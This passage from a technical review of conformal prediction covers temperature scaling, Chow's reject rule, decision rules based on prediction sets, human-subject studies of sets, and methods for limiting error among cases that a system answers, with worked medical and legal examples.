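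The fitted temperatures were below 1 for MobileNet and DenseNet and above 1 for ResNet. With a 90% target, scaling reduced the average APS set from 2.48 labels to 2.30 for MobileNet and from 2.61 to 2.45 for DenseNet, but enlarged it from 2.29 to 2.50 for ResNet. These changes are small, and for ResNet the average varied more than this between splits, but their directions agree with the other two studies. Dabah and Tirer proved that softening lowers APS scores, so Pourkamali-Anaraki's suggestion that softening enlarges the sets by raising the scores can't be right for APS.

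Pourkamali-Anaraki also fitted T and the threshold on the same holdout images. Strictly speaking, this breaks the coverage guarantee, because the classifier has been adjusted to those images but not to new ones. The effect is probably tiny because T is a single number, and coverage stayed at or above 89% in his tests. A correction with many parameters needs to be fitted on separate data from the threshold.

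### Very low and very high temperatures

As the temperature T rises, the average APS or RAPS set grows, peaks and then shrinks, while the coverage gap for the worst-covered classes falls to a minimum and then rises. Dabah and Tirer provide a theory for the whole set-size curve in the 2025 version of their paper.

The high-temperature limit helps explain the second half of the curve. When T is very large, all labels have nearly equal probabilities, so a label's APS score depends almost entirely on its rank. Every image then gets the same number of labels, to within one. The crude method, which does the same, gave much smaller sets than APS in the comparison by Angelopoulos and colleagues. But hard images no longer get larger sets than easy ones, so hard classes lose coverage.

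Rounding errors limit how low T can usefully be set. Suppose a label's logit is 4 below the top one. At T = 0.2 its probability is about exp(−20), or two in a billion. The 32-bit arithmetic that networks commonly use rounds a sum of probabilities this close to 1 to exactly 1. If this happens in enough holdout cases, the threshold also becomes 1 and the sets include every label. Dabah and Tirer kept T at 0.3 or above for this reason, and Xi and colleagues saw APS sets grow again as T fell from 0.2 to 0.12.

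The two teams disagree about which temperatures make coverage more even. Dabah and Tirer found that raising T improved coverage by class, up to a point. Xi and colleagues used the size-stratified coverage violation, which compares coverage between small and large sets, and found that it was usually lowest at a T below 1. Both could be right, because they measured different kinds of evenness. With APS, the largest sets tend to have too much coverage, and a low T shrinks them. The worst-covered classes often have too little coverage, and larger sets raise it. The choice of T therefore depends on which kind of evenness matters to the developer.

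### One temperature for confidence, another for sets

Dabah and Tirer recommend using two temperatures. The system runs the network once, divides the logits by the usual fitted T to get the confidence it reports, and divides the same logits by a second temperature to build the set. The second temperature should be low if the goal is small sets, or near the point where the class gap is smallest if the goal is even coverage across classes.

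The developer can find that point by reusing the labelled cases used to fit the first temperature. For each of a range of second temperatures, the developer finds the threshold on the holdout set, then plots set size and the class gap on the reused cases. Because these cases are separate from the holdout set, the coverage guarantee still holds. In three trials with ResNet-152, 5,000 images for plotting and another 5,000 for the threshold were enough to give curves close to the averages over 100 splits.

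Xi and colleagues choose the temperature T automatically with conformal temperature scaling (ConfTS). For each labelled case, ConfTS measures the gap between the threshold and the APS score of the true label. An ideal set would stop exactly at the true label, making this gap zero, so ConfTS uses the T that minimises the average squared gap. On six ImageNet networks with a 90% target, this gave temperatures between 0.52 and 0.79 and reduced the average APS set from 11.0 labels to 5.0, with coverage still at 90%. The largest reduction was for a vision transformer, from 14.6 labels to 2.3.

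Such temperatures would make an overconfident network even more overconfident, so its probabilities would be unsuitable for display or for a threshold based on costs. If the only aim is small sets, Xi and colleagues recommend LAC over APS, whatever temperature APS uses.

### Matching the probabilities to the set

Using one temperature to build the set and another to report probabilities causes a mismatch between them. A set built for 90% coverage might contain labels whose reported probabilities add up to 0.70 or 0.99. In *Adaptive Temperature Scaling with Conformal Prediction*, Kotelevskii, Moulines and colleagues (2025) remove this mismatch by building the set first, then choosing a temperature for each input so that the probabilities of the labels in its set add up to the target coverage.

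The scan with logits of 3, 1 and 0 gave "healthy" a probability of 0.844. If its prediction set is {healthy} and the target is 90%, that probability must rise to 0.90, which requires a T of about 0.81. The set doesn't change, so its coverage stays the same.

They tested the method on three image datasets after deliberately miscalibrating the networks by sharpening the probabilities for a third of the classes and softening them for another third. The simplest version of their method reduced the average ECE from 22.4% to 3.5%, compared with 6.9% for isotonic regression and 22.3% for ordinary temperature scaling. A single T is poorly suited to correcting this mix of overconfidence and underconfidence, and real networks may not be miscalibrated in this way.

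The method may also lose information despite its low ECE. With a fixed 90% target, every singleton gets a confidence of exactly 0.90, whether the network gave its label 0.85 or 0.999, so a threshold on the new confidence can't separate the safest singletons from the riskiest. Kotelevskii and colleagues also propose versions that combine several coverage targets, which would relax this constraint. These versions had a higher ECE on the two datasets with 100 or more classes.

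*Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (Kazantsev, Moulines and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea into a separate standard of calibration, which concerns the total probability of a set of labels instead of the top label alone. Its method also chooses a temperature for each input. The method outperformed existing ones on this standard and on ECE, class-wise ECE and MCE, particularly on tasks with many classes, where single-label prediction sets are usually less common.

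## When a decision needs a probability and when it needs a set

In theory, someone who wants the best result on average needs to know how likely each outcome is, while someone who wants a guaranteed minimum result in, say, 90% of cases needs only prediction sets with 90% coverage. But people who receive a set still have to choose between its labels, and they don't always choose well.

### Chow's rule

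The simplest decision is whether to answer a case or send it for review. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) showed that the best rule is to answer only when the probability of being right reaches a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a review. If an error is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use the same formula for escalation.

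Chow also showed that, if the probabilities are right, the share of cases that the rule rejects at each threshold is enough to calculate the error rate, without labeling any answers. This works because each answer at confidence p adds 1 − p expected errors. A program that answers 100 scans at 0.96 and 100 at 0.99 should make 4 + 1 = 5 errors on average.

Neither result holds if the probabilities are wrong. An answer with 0.95 confidence should have an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as a review. If only 84% of answers at that confidence are right, the expected loss is 0.16 × 20 = 3.2, and the system should have sent them all for review.

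A low ECE doesn't rule this out. Suppose a program reads 1,000 scans and is perfectly calibrated except on 50 of them, where it reports 0.95 and gets 42 right. Its ECE is only 0.0055, but accepting its readings of those 50 scans leads to 8 errors that cost 160 in total, while reviewing all 50 would cost 50.

A developer who derives the threshold from costs should therefore check accuracy just above it. This takes many labels when errors are expensive. With 100 labelled answers with confidence near 0.95, the standard error of their accuracy is about 0.022, so the estimated cost of an answer has a standard error of about 0.44 reviews.

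*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on classifying remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class. For instance, if a program is overconfident only when it answers "healthy", a higher threshold for that answer can correct this without sending more "malignant" answers for review.

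### Why calibrated probabilities give the best average

With more than two options, the usual approach is to give each combination of action and outcome a utility, a number for how good it is. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, use these utilities for patients who have had a chest X-ray:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
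|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Suppose a model gives a patient probabilities of 0.80 for normal, 0.15 for COVID-19, 0.03 for pneumonia and 0.02 for lung opacity. The expected utility of no action is 0.80 × 10 + 0.02 × 1 = 8.02. Ordering more tests is second with 4.81, so a doctor who wants the highest expected utility should take no action.

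If the model is calibrated, no other rule based only on its forecasts can do better on average than this. Calibration means that among all patients who receive exactly these four probabilities, 80% are normal, 15% have COVID-19, and so on, so the average utility of each action in this group equals the value the doctor calculated. The same is true for every other forecast.

A decision that depends on the probability of COVID-19 requires full-vector calibration, because that probability matters even when COVID-19 isn't the top answer. Top-answer calibration is enough for choosing between answering and reviewing, as long as all errors are equally serious. A constant forecaster can meet either standard, as Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, points out, but its forecasts lead to the same action for everyone.

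### A guaranteed minimum needs only a set

Some people care more about avoiding bad outcomes than about the average outcome. Kiyani and colleagues describe such a person as choosing an action for each patient and promising a minimum utility. The person tries to make the promised utilities as high as possible on average, but the promises must hold for at least 1 − α of patients. For a single patient, an action's value at risk, a term from finance, is the highest utility that the action reaches with probability 1 − α.

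At a miss rate of 0.1, a doctor who does nothing for the patient above can promise only 0, because the chance of pneumonia or COVID-19 is 18%, more than the 10% allowed. Ordering more tests lets the doctor promise 4.

The doctor could have reached the same decision from a prediction set. The smallest set with at least 90% probability is {normal, COVID-19}:

| Action | Expected utility | Worst utility in the set |
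|---|---|---|
| No action | 8.02 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 2.43 | 2 |
| Quarantine | 3.27 | 2 |
| More tests | 4.81 | 4 |

The max-min rule takes the action whose worst outcome in the set is best, which here means more tests. It guarantees at least that worst-case utility whenever the set contains the true condition, which happens in at least 90% of cases. However, it lowers expected utility from 8.02 to 4.81.

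Kiyani and colleagues prove that if α is below 0.5, the max-min rule is the best worst-case strategy for a person who knows only the sets and their average coverage. The worst case here ranges over all the data distributions that fit the stated coverage. They also prove that even a person who knew the true probability of every condition for every patient could do no better than to apply the max-min rule to well-chosen sets.

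Simeone's short proof for a single patient starts with the best action and the best outcome it can guarantee with probability at least 1 − α. It then collects every condition under which the action does at least that well. These conditions have a total probability of at least 1 − α, so they form a valid set. The action's worst outcome within this set is at least as good as the guaranteed one, so using the max-min rule does not lower the guarantee.

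A well-chosen set depends on the utilities and can differ from the LAC or APS set. Suppose another patient has probabilities of 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.31 for COVID-19, 0.10 for normal and 0.09 for lung opacity. Taking the most likely conditions first gives pneumonia, COVID-19 and normal, and the highest worst-case utility of any action is 4. Replacing "normal" with the less likely "lung opacity" still gives 90% coverage, but ordering more tests then has a worst-case utility of 7.

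Since the true probabilities are unknown, Kiyani and colleagues propose Risk-Averse Calibration (RAC), which builds such sets from a classifier's probabilities and a holdout set. Its guarantee requires the holdout cases and the new case to be exchangeable. RAC needs the classifier's probabilities to choose good sets, so poor probabilities make the promises lower, but the promises still hold at the chosen rate.

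The utilities must also be known when RAC builds the sets, and the action must not change the outcome that the sets describe. Antibiotics don't change whether a patient had pneumonia at the time of the X-ray, but they do affect whether the patient recovers. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) extends the theory to outcomes that the action affects by using a separate set for each action. Because coverage holds only on average, the guarantees can also fail at a rate much higher than α for some groups of patients.

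### The chest X-ray experiment

Kiyani and colleagues tested RAC on a public database of chest X-rays with the four conditions in the table. They used 70% of the images for training, 10% as the holdout set and 20% for testing. They compared RAC with the max-min rule applied to three other kinds of set, including LAC and an APS-type score. They also compared it with a rule that maximized expected utility after recalibrating the same network.

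RAC gave the highest average promise at every miss rate tested. The expected-utility rule had the highest average utility, as the theory predicts, but it took no action for more than 60% of the patients with COVID-19. With a miss rate of 0.02, RAC took no action for fewer than 10% of them, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a similar test on film recommendations, with a miss rate of 0.05, RAC recommended 75% fewer films that users disliked, and its average utility was 15% lower.

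These results favour sets less clearly than they seem to. Under the table of utilities, taking no action can have a higher expected utility than ordering more tests only if the probability of "normal" is above about 0.54. The recalibrated model must therefore have assigned most of the COVID-19 patients a probability of "normal" above that threshold, which means it failed to separate them from normal cases.

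The table also sets a fairly low penalty for missing COVID-19. Doing nothing for a patient who has it loses 10 points compared with quarantine, while quarantining a healthy person loses 8. A hospital that considers a missed case far worse can change its utility, for example from 0 to −50. The expected utility of no action for the first patient then falls from 8.02 to 0.52, and more tests become the best choice on average too. A max-min rule is more useful when people can't agree on such a number or when they want a guaranteed minimum.

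### What happens outside the set

The max-min rule gives no weight to labels outside the set, however bad their consequences. Suppose a set with a miss rate of 0.05 contains "healthy" and "benign" but not "malignant". Sending the patient home has a loss of 0 if the scan is healthy, 2 if the growth is benign and 200 if it is malignant. A biopsy always has a loss of 5. Within the set, the worst loss is 2 for sending the patient home and 5 for a biopsy, so the max-min choice is to send the patient home.

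Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive the best rule for someone who has only a set but wants a low expected cost. In the worst case, the true label is the costliest one outside the set with probability α, and otherwise the costliest one inside it. The worst expected cost of an action is then:

worst cost inside + α × (worst cost outside − worst cost inside)

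The second term counts only if it is positive. Sending the patient home gives 2 + 0.05 × 198 = 11.9, so the biopsy is better. In tests that included medical diagnosis, Wang and Dobriban's method made fewer critical mistakes than max-min rules, especially when labels outside the set carried large losses. Their derivation assumes that coverage holds for every input. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions, so in practice they apply the rule to sets whose coverage holds only on average.

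The formula is cautious because it has to use 5% as the chance of "malignant". If a calibrated model put the chance at 0.1%, the expected loss from sending the patient home would be at most about 2.2, and the biopsy would not be worth doing. A set can't distinguish this patient from one with a 5% chance, so a good probability is more useful for minimizing expected loss.

### The objection that a set doesn't determine a decision

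Hullman and colleagues make a broader objection. A set gives no indication of which of its labels are likelier, so someone who wants the best average result can't tell how to use it. The chest X-ray table shows how much this can matter. Keep pneumonia at 0.03 and lung opacity at 0.02, and vary the other two probabilities. The smallest set with 90% coverage is {normal, COVID-19} in all three cases, but the best action on average is different each time:

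| Normal | COVID-19 | Best action on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.15 | No action |
| 0.50 | 0.45 | More tests |
| 0.15 | 0.80 | Quarantine |

A prediction set does not give a probability for each label in it, so people have to decide how to interpret it, and Hullman and colleagues describe several ways they might do so. Suppose half of all scans are healthy, a third benign and a sixth malignant, and a doctor receives the set {benign, malignant} with 95% coverage. A doctor who divides the 95% in proportion to these frequencies will assign a probability of 0.63 to benign and 0.32 to malignant. One who picks a label from the set at random treats the two as equally likely. A third might use the set only to check a diagnosis already made, or as a shortlist to avoid considering every condition.

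None of these doctors uses the information fully. Ideally, a doctor would know how often each condition occurs among patients who receive exactly this set, but would then hardly need the coverage guarantee. A doctor who knew how the scans relate to the conditions wouldn't need the set.

The best design for prediction sets also depends on how people use them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates an expert who always recognizes the right label if it is in the set, and a guesser who picks a label from the set at random. With 90% coverage and three labels in every set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 30%. Adding labels to raise coverage helps the expert but may hurt the guesser.

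The other half of the objection is that people may know things the model doesn't. A model might be right on 96% of the scans to which it gives a confidence of 0.96, but on only 70% of those scans when the patient is coughing blood. A doctor who can see the patient should then disregard the 0.96. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects calibrated probabilities as much as sets. In principle, a forecast calibrated given both the model's prediction and the doctor's would solve it, but fitting one requires records of doctors' judgements.

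Doctors may also misunderstand the coverage guarantee, which holds only on average over patients. In *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica Hullman criticizes a medical commentary for presenting conformal prediction as a source of personalized uncertainty.

Hullman and colleagues accept that planning for the worst outcome may be reasonable in medical diagnosis and treatment. Their point about likelihood is also strongest when people see only the set. A program can show a probability next to each label, but those probabilities then need to be calibrated.

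### How people perform with sets

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues compared prediction sets with stated confidence. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from ImageNet's 1,000 labels. One group had no help. Each of the other groups saw either the model's top answer with its softmax confidence, the ten most likely answers with their softmax confidences, or a RAPS set built for 95% coverage. The set listed its labels in order of confidence but didn't show the numbers. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy artificial blur, snow or frost.

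Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with the top answer, 64% with ten answers and 66% with the set. The differences between the displays were larger for particular kinds of photograph. "Easy" and "hard" in the table refer to how much probability the model gave to the true label:

| Photographs | Average labels in the set | Top answer | Ten answers | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted, easy | 17 | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
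| Ordinary, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Corrupted, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Corrupted, hard, larger sets | 91 | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Of the three displays, sets did worst where the model was reliable and best where it wasn't. But on the photographs in the last row, people got 52.2% right without help, so the sets gave no advantage and the other two displays lowered accuracy. Long sets were also hard to use on ordinary photographs. For hard ones, where each set had about 52 labels, 90% of the sets contained the right label, but people found it only 52.8% of the time.

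The advantage on hard photographs may have little to do with how the answers were displayed. For the corrupted photographs, 90% of the sets contained the right label. The ten-answer lists contained it for only 60% of the photographs with smaller sets and 20% of those with larger sets. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the study, writes in a blog post that coverage stayed above 80% across the corrupted images and that the researchers would have had to cherry-pick photographs to make coverage fail. The experiment therefore can't show how people do when it fails. It also didn't test recalibrated confidences or sets with probabilities attached.

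The clearest evidence for sets comes from *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered trial with 450 participants. The three tasks were to identify objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, and types of name in Wikipedia sentences. On each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers, and 50 saw a conformal set built to have the same coverage as the top three. Neither display ranked the answers or showed the model's confidence in them.

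On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three answers (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with three answers. The sets averaged 1.7 to 2.5 labels and helped most when they contained only one label. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotions task with sets averaging 2.77 labels instead of 2.49, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

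This is good evidence that a list should vary in length with the model's uncertainty. It doesn't show that a set is better than a top answer with a calibrated confidence, because nobody in the trial saw such an answer. The model's top answer was also more accurate than people with sets on two of the three tasks. On the emotion task, it was right 67.2% of the time.

Prediction sets can be more useful when people aren't allowed to choose anything outside them. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) summarizes research by Straitouri and colleagues in which this restriction made experts more accurate than when they could overrule the set. Zhang and colleagues describe a follow-up with real people and 16 labels, which had a similar result when the model was well calibrated. But the restriction guarantees an error whenever the set omits the right label, even if the expert knows it, so it suits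 tasks where people have little information of their own.

### Unequal benefits

Sets can also help more with some groups of cases than with others. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave 600 participants one of three tasks: identifying occupations from photographs, identifying them from short biographies, or recognizing emotions in recorded speech. Some participants saw ordinary conformal sets with 90% coverage. Others saw sets with a separate threshold for each group to equalize coverage, the usual way to make sets fair.

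The table shows how the sets changed the odds of a right answer compared with no help. A value of 1.34 means the odds were 34% higher. The groups are the people in the photographs, biographies and recordings, not the participants.

| Task | Group | Ordinary sets | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Older | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
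| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Speech | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Speech | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

Equalizing coverage across groups made the benefits more uneven on all three tasks. To raise coverage for a group the model does poorly on, the program has to give that group larger sets, and people do worse with larger sets. On the photographs, separate thresholds cut the largest gap in coverage between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but raised the largest gap in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels. The drop in accuracy for older people was not statistically significant by itself, though the overall pattern was consistent.

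Cresswell and colleagues recommend equalizing set size across groups instead of coverage. That makes sense when people choose from the sets, but it can leave the harder group with lower coverage. If a program applies the max-min rule automatically, lower coverage means that the rule's guarantees fail more often for that group. Kiyani and colleagues note that their main results extend to guarantees for each group separately, so a hospital that automates the rule should still aim for equal coverage.

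## Abstention and escalation rules, and the errors among answered cases

A system that acts on its own needs a single answer. Such systems commonly use the singleton rule, acting if the prediction set contains exactly one label and otherwise abstaining or asking for help. Coverage is an average over all cases, so it may not hold for the subset on which the system acts.

### The case for the singleton rule

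*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) describes KnowNo, an early system for deciding when a robot should ask a person for help. A language model proposes several next steps with a probability for each, and conformal prediction keeps the plausible ones in a prediction set. If someone asks for "the cup" and there are two cups on the table, the set may include picking up either one, in which case the robot asks which to take. If only one step is left, the robot carries it out.

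The argument for coverage is strong here because the user picks the miss rate, the guarantee holds for any model, and the size of the prediction set determines when to ask for help. Nobody has to calibrate a probability or choose a threshold for it.

Coverage also limits how often the robot fails a task when it can ask a person for help. Suppose the prediction sets miss the right answer in at most 10% of cases, and the person always answers correctly when asked. The robot then fails only when it acts on a set whose single option is wrong. Those cases are among the misses, so at least 90% of tasks succeed. In simulations and on real robots, KnowNo reached the completion rates that users chose, with 10 to 24% less human help than methods without a guarantee.

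Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the person gives bad help. The guarantee also counts successes that depended on the person's help, so an operator needs a separate measure of how often the robot is wrong when it acts alone.

### How many of the misses can fall on singletons

Take 1,000 cases with 90% coverage, of which 600 have a singleton. There are 100 misses. If all of them fall on singletons, the system is wrong on 100 of the 600 cases it answers, a selective error of 16.7%. If they all fall on larger sets, the selective error is zero. The general bound is:

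selective error = share of cases with a wrong singleton / share with a singleton ≤ α / share with a singleton

At a miss rate of 0.1, the upper bound on the error rate among answered cases is 11% if nine in ten cases have a prediction set with exactly one label, and 20% if half do. If only one in ten does, the bound is 100%, so every answer could be wrong.

With two labels, a prediction set containing both always includes the true one, so every miss is a singleton or an empty set. Normally, all misses are singletons, which is the worst case for selective error (the error rate among singletons). If there are no empty sets, the selective error is exactly the observed share of misses divided by the share of singletons.

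### Court cases where every method met its coverage target

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested the singleton rule on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The task was to predict from the facts whether the Court had found a violation, so there were two labels, and the program never returned an empty set. (Saka works at JudicialMind, a legal AI company.) These are averages over 200 random splits:

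| Coverage target | Answer rate | Selective error | Bound on selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 52.0% | 14.6% | 19.2% |
| 95% | 29.1% | 14.1% | 17.2% |

Halving the permitted misses cut the answer rate by almost half but hardly changed the error among answered cases. Neither result is good. The Court found a violation in 89.8% of the cases, so a program that always answered "violation" would have been wrong only 10.2% of the time. When Saka chose thresholds to limit the error among answered cases directly, it fell to 3.2%, at an answer rate of 14%.

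Saka also compared ways of combining evidence, using 200 cases split equally between the two outcomes. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored each paragraph of facts, and several formulas merged the scores into one probability per case. Every method met its coverage target, but abstaining lowered the error rate by 31 to 35 percentage points with formulas that update the odds with each paragraph, and by only 11 to 17 points with a simple average or the language model's own probability for the whole case. Saka concludes that the odds-updating formulas roughly double the value of abstaining.

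That conclusion is doubtful, because a method that starts with more errors has more to remove, and the formulas had made calibration much worse. With Opus and a 90% target, the system answered 21.5% of the cases using the formulas and 50.6% using the model's own probability. Wrong answers made up 4.7% of all cases with the formulas and 7.3% without them, which gives selective errors of about 22% and 14%. The formulas led to fewer wrong answers only because the system answered far fewer cases.

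Dempster–Shafer combination, an older method for merging uncertain evidence, did worst. In a test on all 1,000 cases, about three-quarters of its singletons were wrong. It still met its coverage target because it produced few singletons, and its many two-label sets always contained the correct label.

### Sets designed to produce more singletons

The bound suggests that producing more singletons at the same coverage would help. Ren and colleagues proposed this as future work for KnowNo, since it would mean fewer questions for the person. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2026), in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, developed a score for this purpose, SOCOP, which minimizes the share of sets with more than one label plus a penalty of λ times the average set size.

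The table shows their results for a ResNet-152 on ImageNet, with 95% coverage for every method. The last column is 0.05 divided by the share of singletons. Empty sets were too rare to matter.

| Method | Average labels per set | Singletons | Bound on selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPS | 3.16 | 39.7% | 12.6% |
| LAC | 2.27 | 53.4% | 9.4% |
| SOCOP | 2.48 | 63.0% | 7.9% |
| SOCOP with λ = 0 | 249 | 75.1% | 6.7% |

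SOCOP gave many more singletons than LAC, with only slightly larger sets. The same was true for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, where singletons rose from 32.5% to 41.3% of questions.

Reducing the upper bound on the selective error doesn't necessarily reduce the error itself. The extra singletons come from cases where LAC would have returned several labels, and those cases are probably harder. Wang, Sun and Dobriban report coverage, set size and the share of singletons, but not how often the singletons were wrong. A developer would have to measure that error rate before letting a system act on singletons.

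In the last row, λ = 0, so the program returns its top answer if the confidence is high enough and all 1,000 labels if it isn't. This is ordinary abstention by threshold. The full set always contains the correct label, so every miss is a wrong singleton. The bound of 6.7% is therefore close to the actual selective error. Here, a coverage target of 95% means wrong answers make up at most 5% of all cases.

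### Limiting the selective error directly

A developer can choose the confidence threshold to control the error rate among answered cases. This selective error is harder to control than an average over all cases because it is a ratio, and the threshold changes both the number of errors and the number of answers (Yu and Liu, 2026, *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*).

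Suppose a hospital has 1,000 holdout cases for the program that reads scans and wants a selective error of at most 5%. The last column below is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would still have a 5% chance of occurring.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |
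| 0.90 | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| 0.85 | 650 | 26 | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.80 | 750 | 36 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| 0.75 | 850 | 51 | 6.0% | 7.5% |

The hospital would pick a threshold of 0.80 and answer 75% of cases if it used the observed error. Using the upper bound, it would pick 0.90 and answer only 50%, but it would be better protected against a holdout set whose error rate was low by chance.

Each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, so a developer who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one has a greater than 5% risk of relying on a bound that is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 method limits this risk by searching in a few steps and dividing the 5% among them. Learn then Test, a general framework for choosing such settings, treats each threshold as a hypothesis to test. One of its procedures tests the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stops at the first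 failure, so it doesn't need to divide the 5%. In the table, the first failure is at 0.85, so the procedure returns 0.90.

Showing that the error rate is below a small limit requires many labelled cases. Even with no errors, the upper bound on the error rate drops below 5% only once the program has answered 59 holdout cases, and below 1% only after 299.

A program can satisfy any error limit by answering almost nothing. Yu and Liu therefore certify a minimum answer rate as well as a maximum error. If the program answers 500 of 1,000 holdout cases, the hospital can be 95% confident that it will answer more than about 47% of cases in the long run. On one image dataset, their method certified higher answer rates than a standard bound did, but it had no advantage on another.

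A limit on selective error also applies to an average, so the least confident answers can have a much higher error rate than the rest. Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 adds 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, but the observed error rate across all answers is still under 5%. If the hospital knows how harmful an error is, Chow's rule handles this better because it applies to each group of cases separately.

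### Guarantees on average and with high probability

The Clopper–Pearson approach gives a high-probability guarantee, meaning that at most 5% of holdout sets lead to a threshold whose true selective error is above the limit. A weaker guarantee, like the usual one for coverage, holds only on average over holdout sets. That may be enough for a company that fits hundreds of separate thresholds, but a hospital with a single threshold has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

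Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, aim for the average. They start from the fact that selective error is at most α exactly when the expected number of wrong answers minus α times the expected number of answers is at most zero. (Here α is the limit on the selective error, not a miss rate.) On the holdout set, they require:

wrong answers + 1 ≤ α × answers

In the table above, a threshold of 0.80 meets this condition, since 37 is less than 0.05 × 750 = 37.5, but 0.75 does not. With the 0.80 threshold, the hospital could answer 75% of cases instead of 50%. If there were no errors, 20 answered holdout cases instead of 59 would be enough for a 5% limit.

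The tests of LEC covered question answering with eight language models and 500 random splits per setting. With Qwen2.5-14B on the TriviaQA benchmark and a 5% limit on selective error, LEC accepted 71.9% of the model's correct answers, while the Clopper–Pearson method accepted 62.4%. In one test on another benchmark, the average selective error was 4.97%, close to the limit.

LEC's average guarantee also comes with a proof that it holds for any number of holdout cases, but a simple example contradicts it. Suppose a program is wrong on 10% of cases and its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. Then 10% of its answers are wrong at every threshold, so under a 5% limit it should never answer. But there is a 12% chance that its 20 most confident holdout answers are all right, which satisfies LEC's condition. Whenever that happens, the program answers new cases and gets 10% of them wrong.

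LEC's proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the holdout cases, although the threshold depends only on the holdout cases. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, also point out that the standard theorem for such averages requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. LEC's loss can rise or fall, because rejecting a right answer raises it and rejecting a wrong one lowers it. They propose a similar method and claim only that it controls the error as the holdout set grows without limit. In practice, LEC's excess error is probably small when the confidence is informative and there are thousands of holdout cases, as in the experiments.

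*Selective Conformal Risk Control* describes a method that first rejects low-confidence cases and then builds prediction sets with guaranteed coverage among the rest. Setting the rejection threshold from the holdout set alone would treat the new case differently from the holdout cases, so the accepted cases would no longer be exchangeable. One version of the method therefore recalculates the threshold for every new case, including that case's confidence. This doesn't require the new case's label and gives an exact guarantee on average. A faster version reuses one threshold and has a guarantee that holds with high probability. Both versions limit misses among accepted cases, but they can return several labels for a case instead of a single answer.

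### Errors as a share of all cases

Wrong answers are easier to limit as a share of all cases than as a share of answered cases. The share of all cases, called the joint risk, equals the answer rate times the selective error. Its denominator is fixed and a stricter threshold can only remove errors, so conformal risk control applies. This method extends the rank argument from misses to other losses. For n holdout cases, it picks the loosest threshold at which the number of wrong answers plus one, divided by n + 1, is within the limit. With 200 holdout cases and a limit of 10%, it allows up to 19 wrong answers.

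In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used this rule for a system that translates instructions into temporal logic, a formal language that robot planners can execute. A prediction set is of little use here because a planner needs exactly one formula and the number of possible formulas is unlimited. The researchers scored each formula both by having one language model translate it back into English and another compare the result with the instruction, and by checking how often five repeated translations agreed.

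The comparison rule accepted every formula that passed the threshold a coverage target would give on the same scores. The table shows the joint risk with GPT-5.2 as the translator, averaged over 100 random splits.

| Difficulty | Error without abstaining | Rule | Limit 5% | Limit 10% | Limit 20% | Limit 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 42.3% | Coverage | 34.9% | 32.6% | 27.5% | 23.7% |
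| | | Risk control | no answers | 6.9% | 19.0% | 29.3% |
| Medium | 43.4% | Coverage | 37.1% | 32.9% | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| | | Risk control | 4.6% | 9.7% | 19.2% | 30.1% |
| Hard | 55.1% | Coverage | 48.5% | 37.3% | 23.3% | 18.3% |
| | | Risk control | 1.2% | 9.4% | 18.4% | 29.1% |

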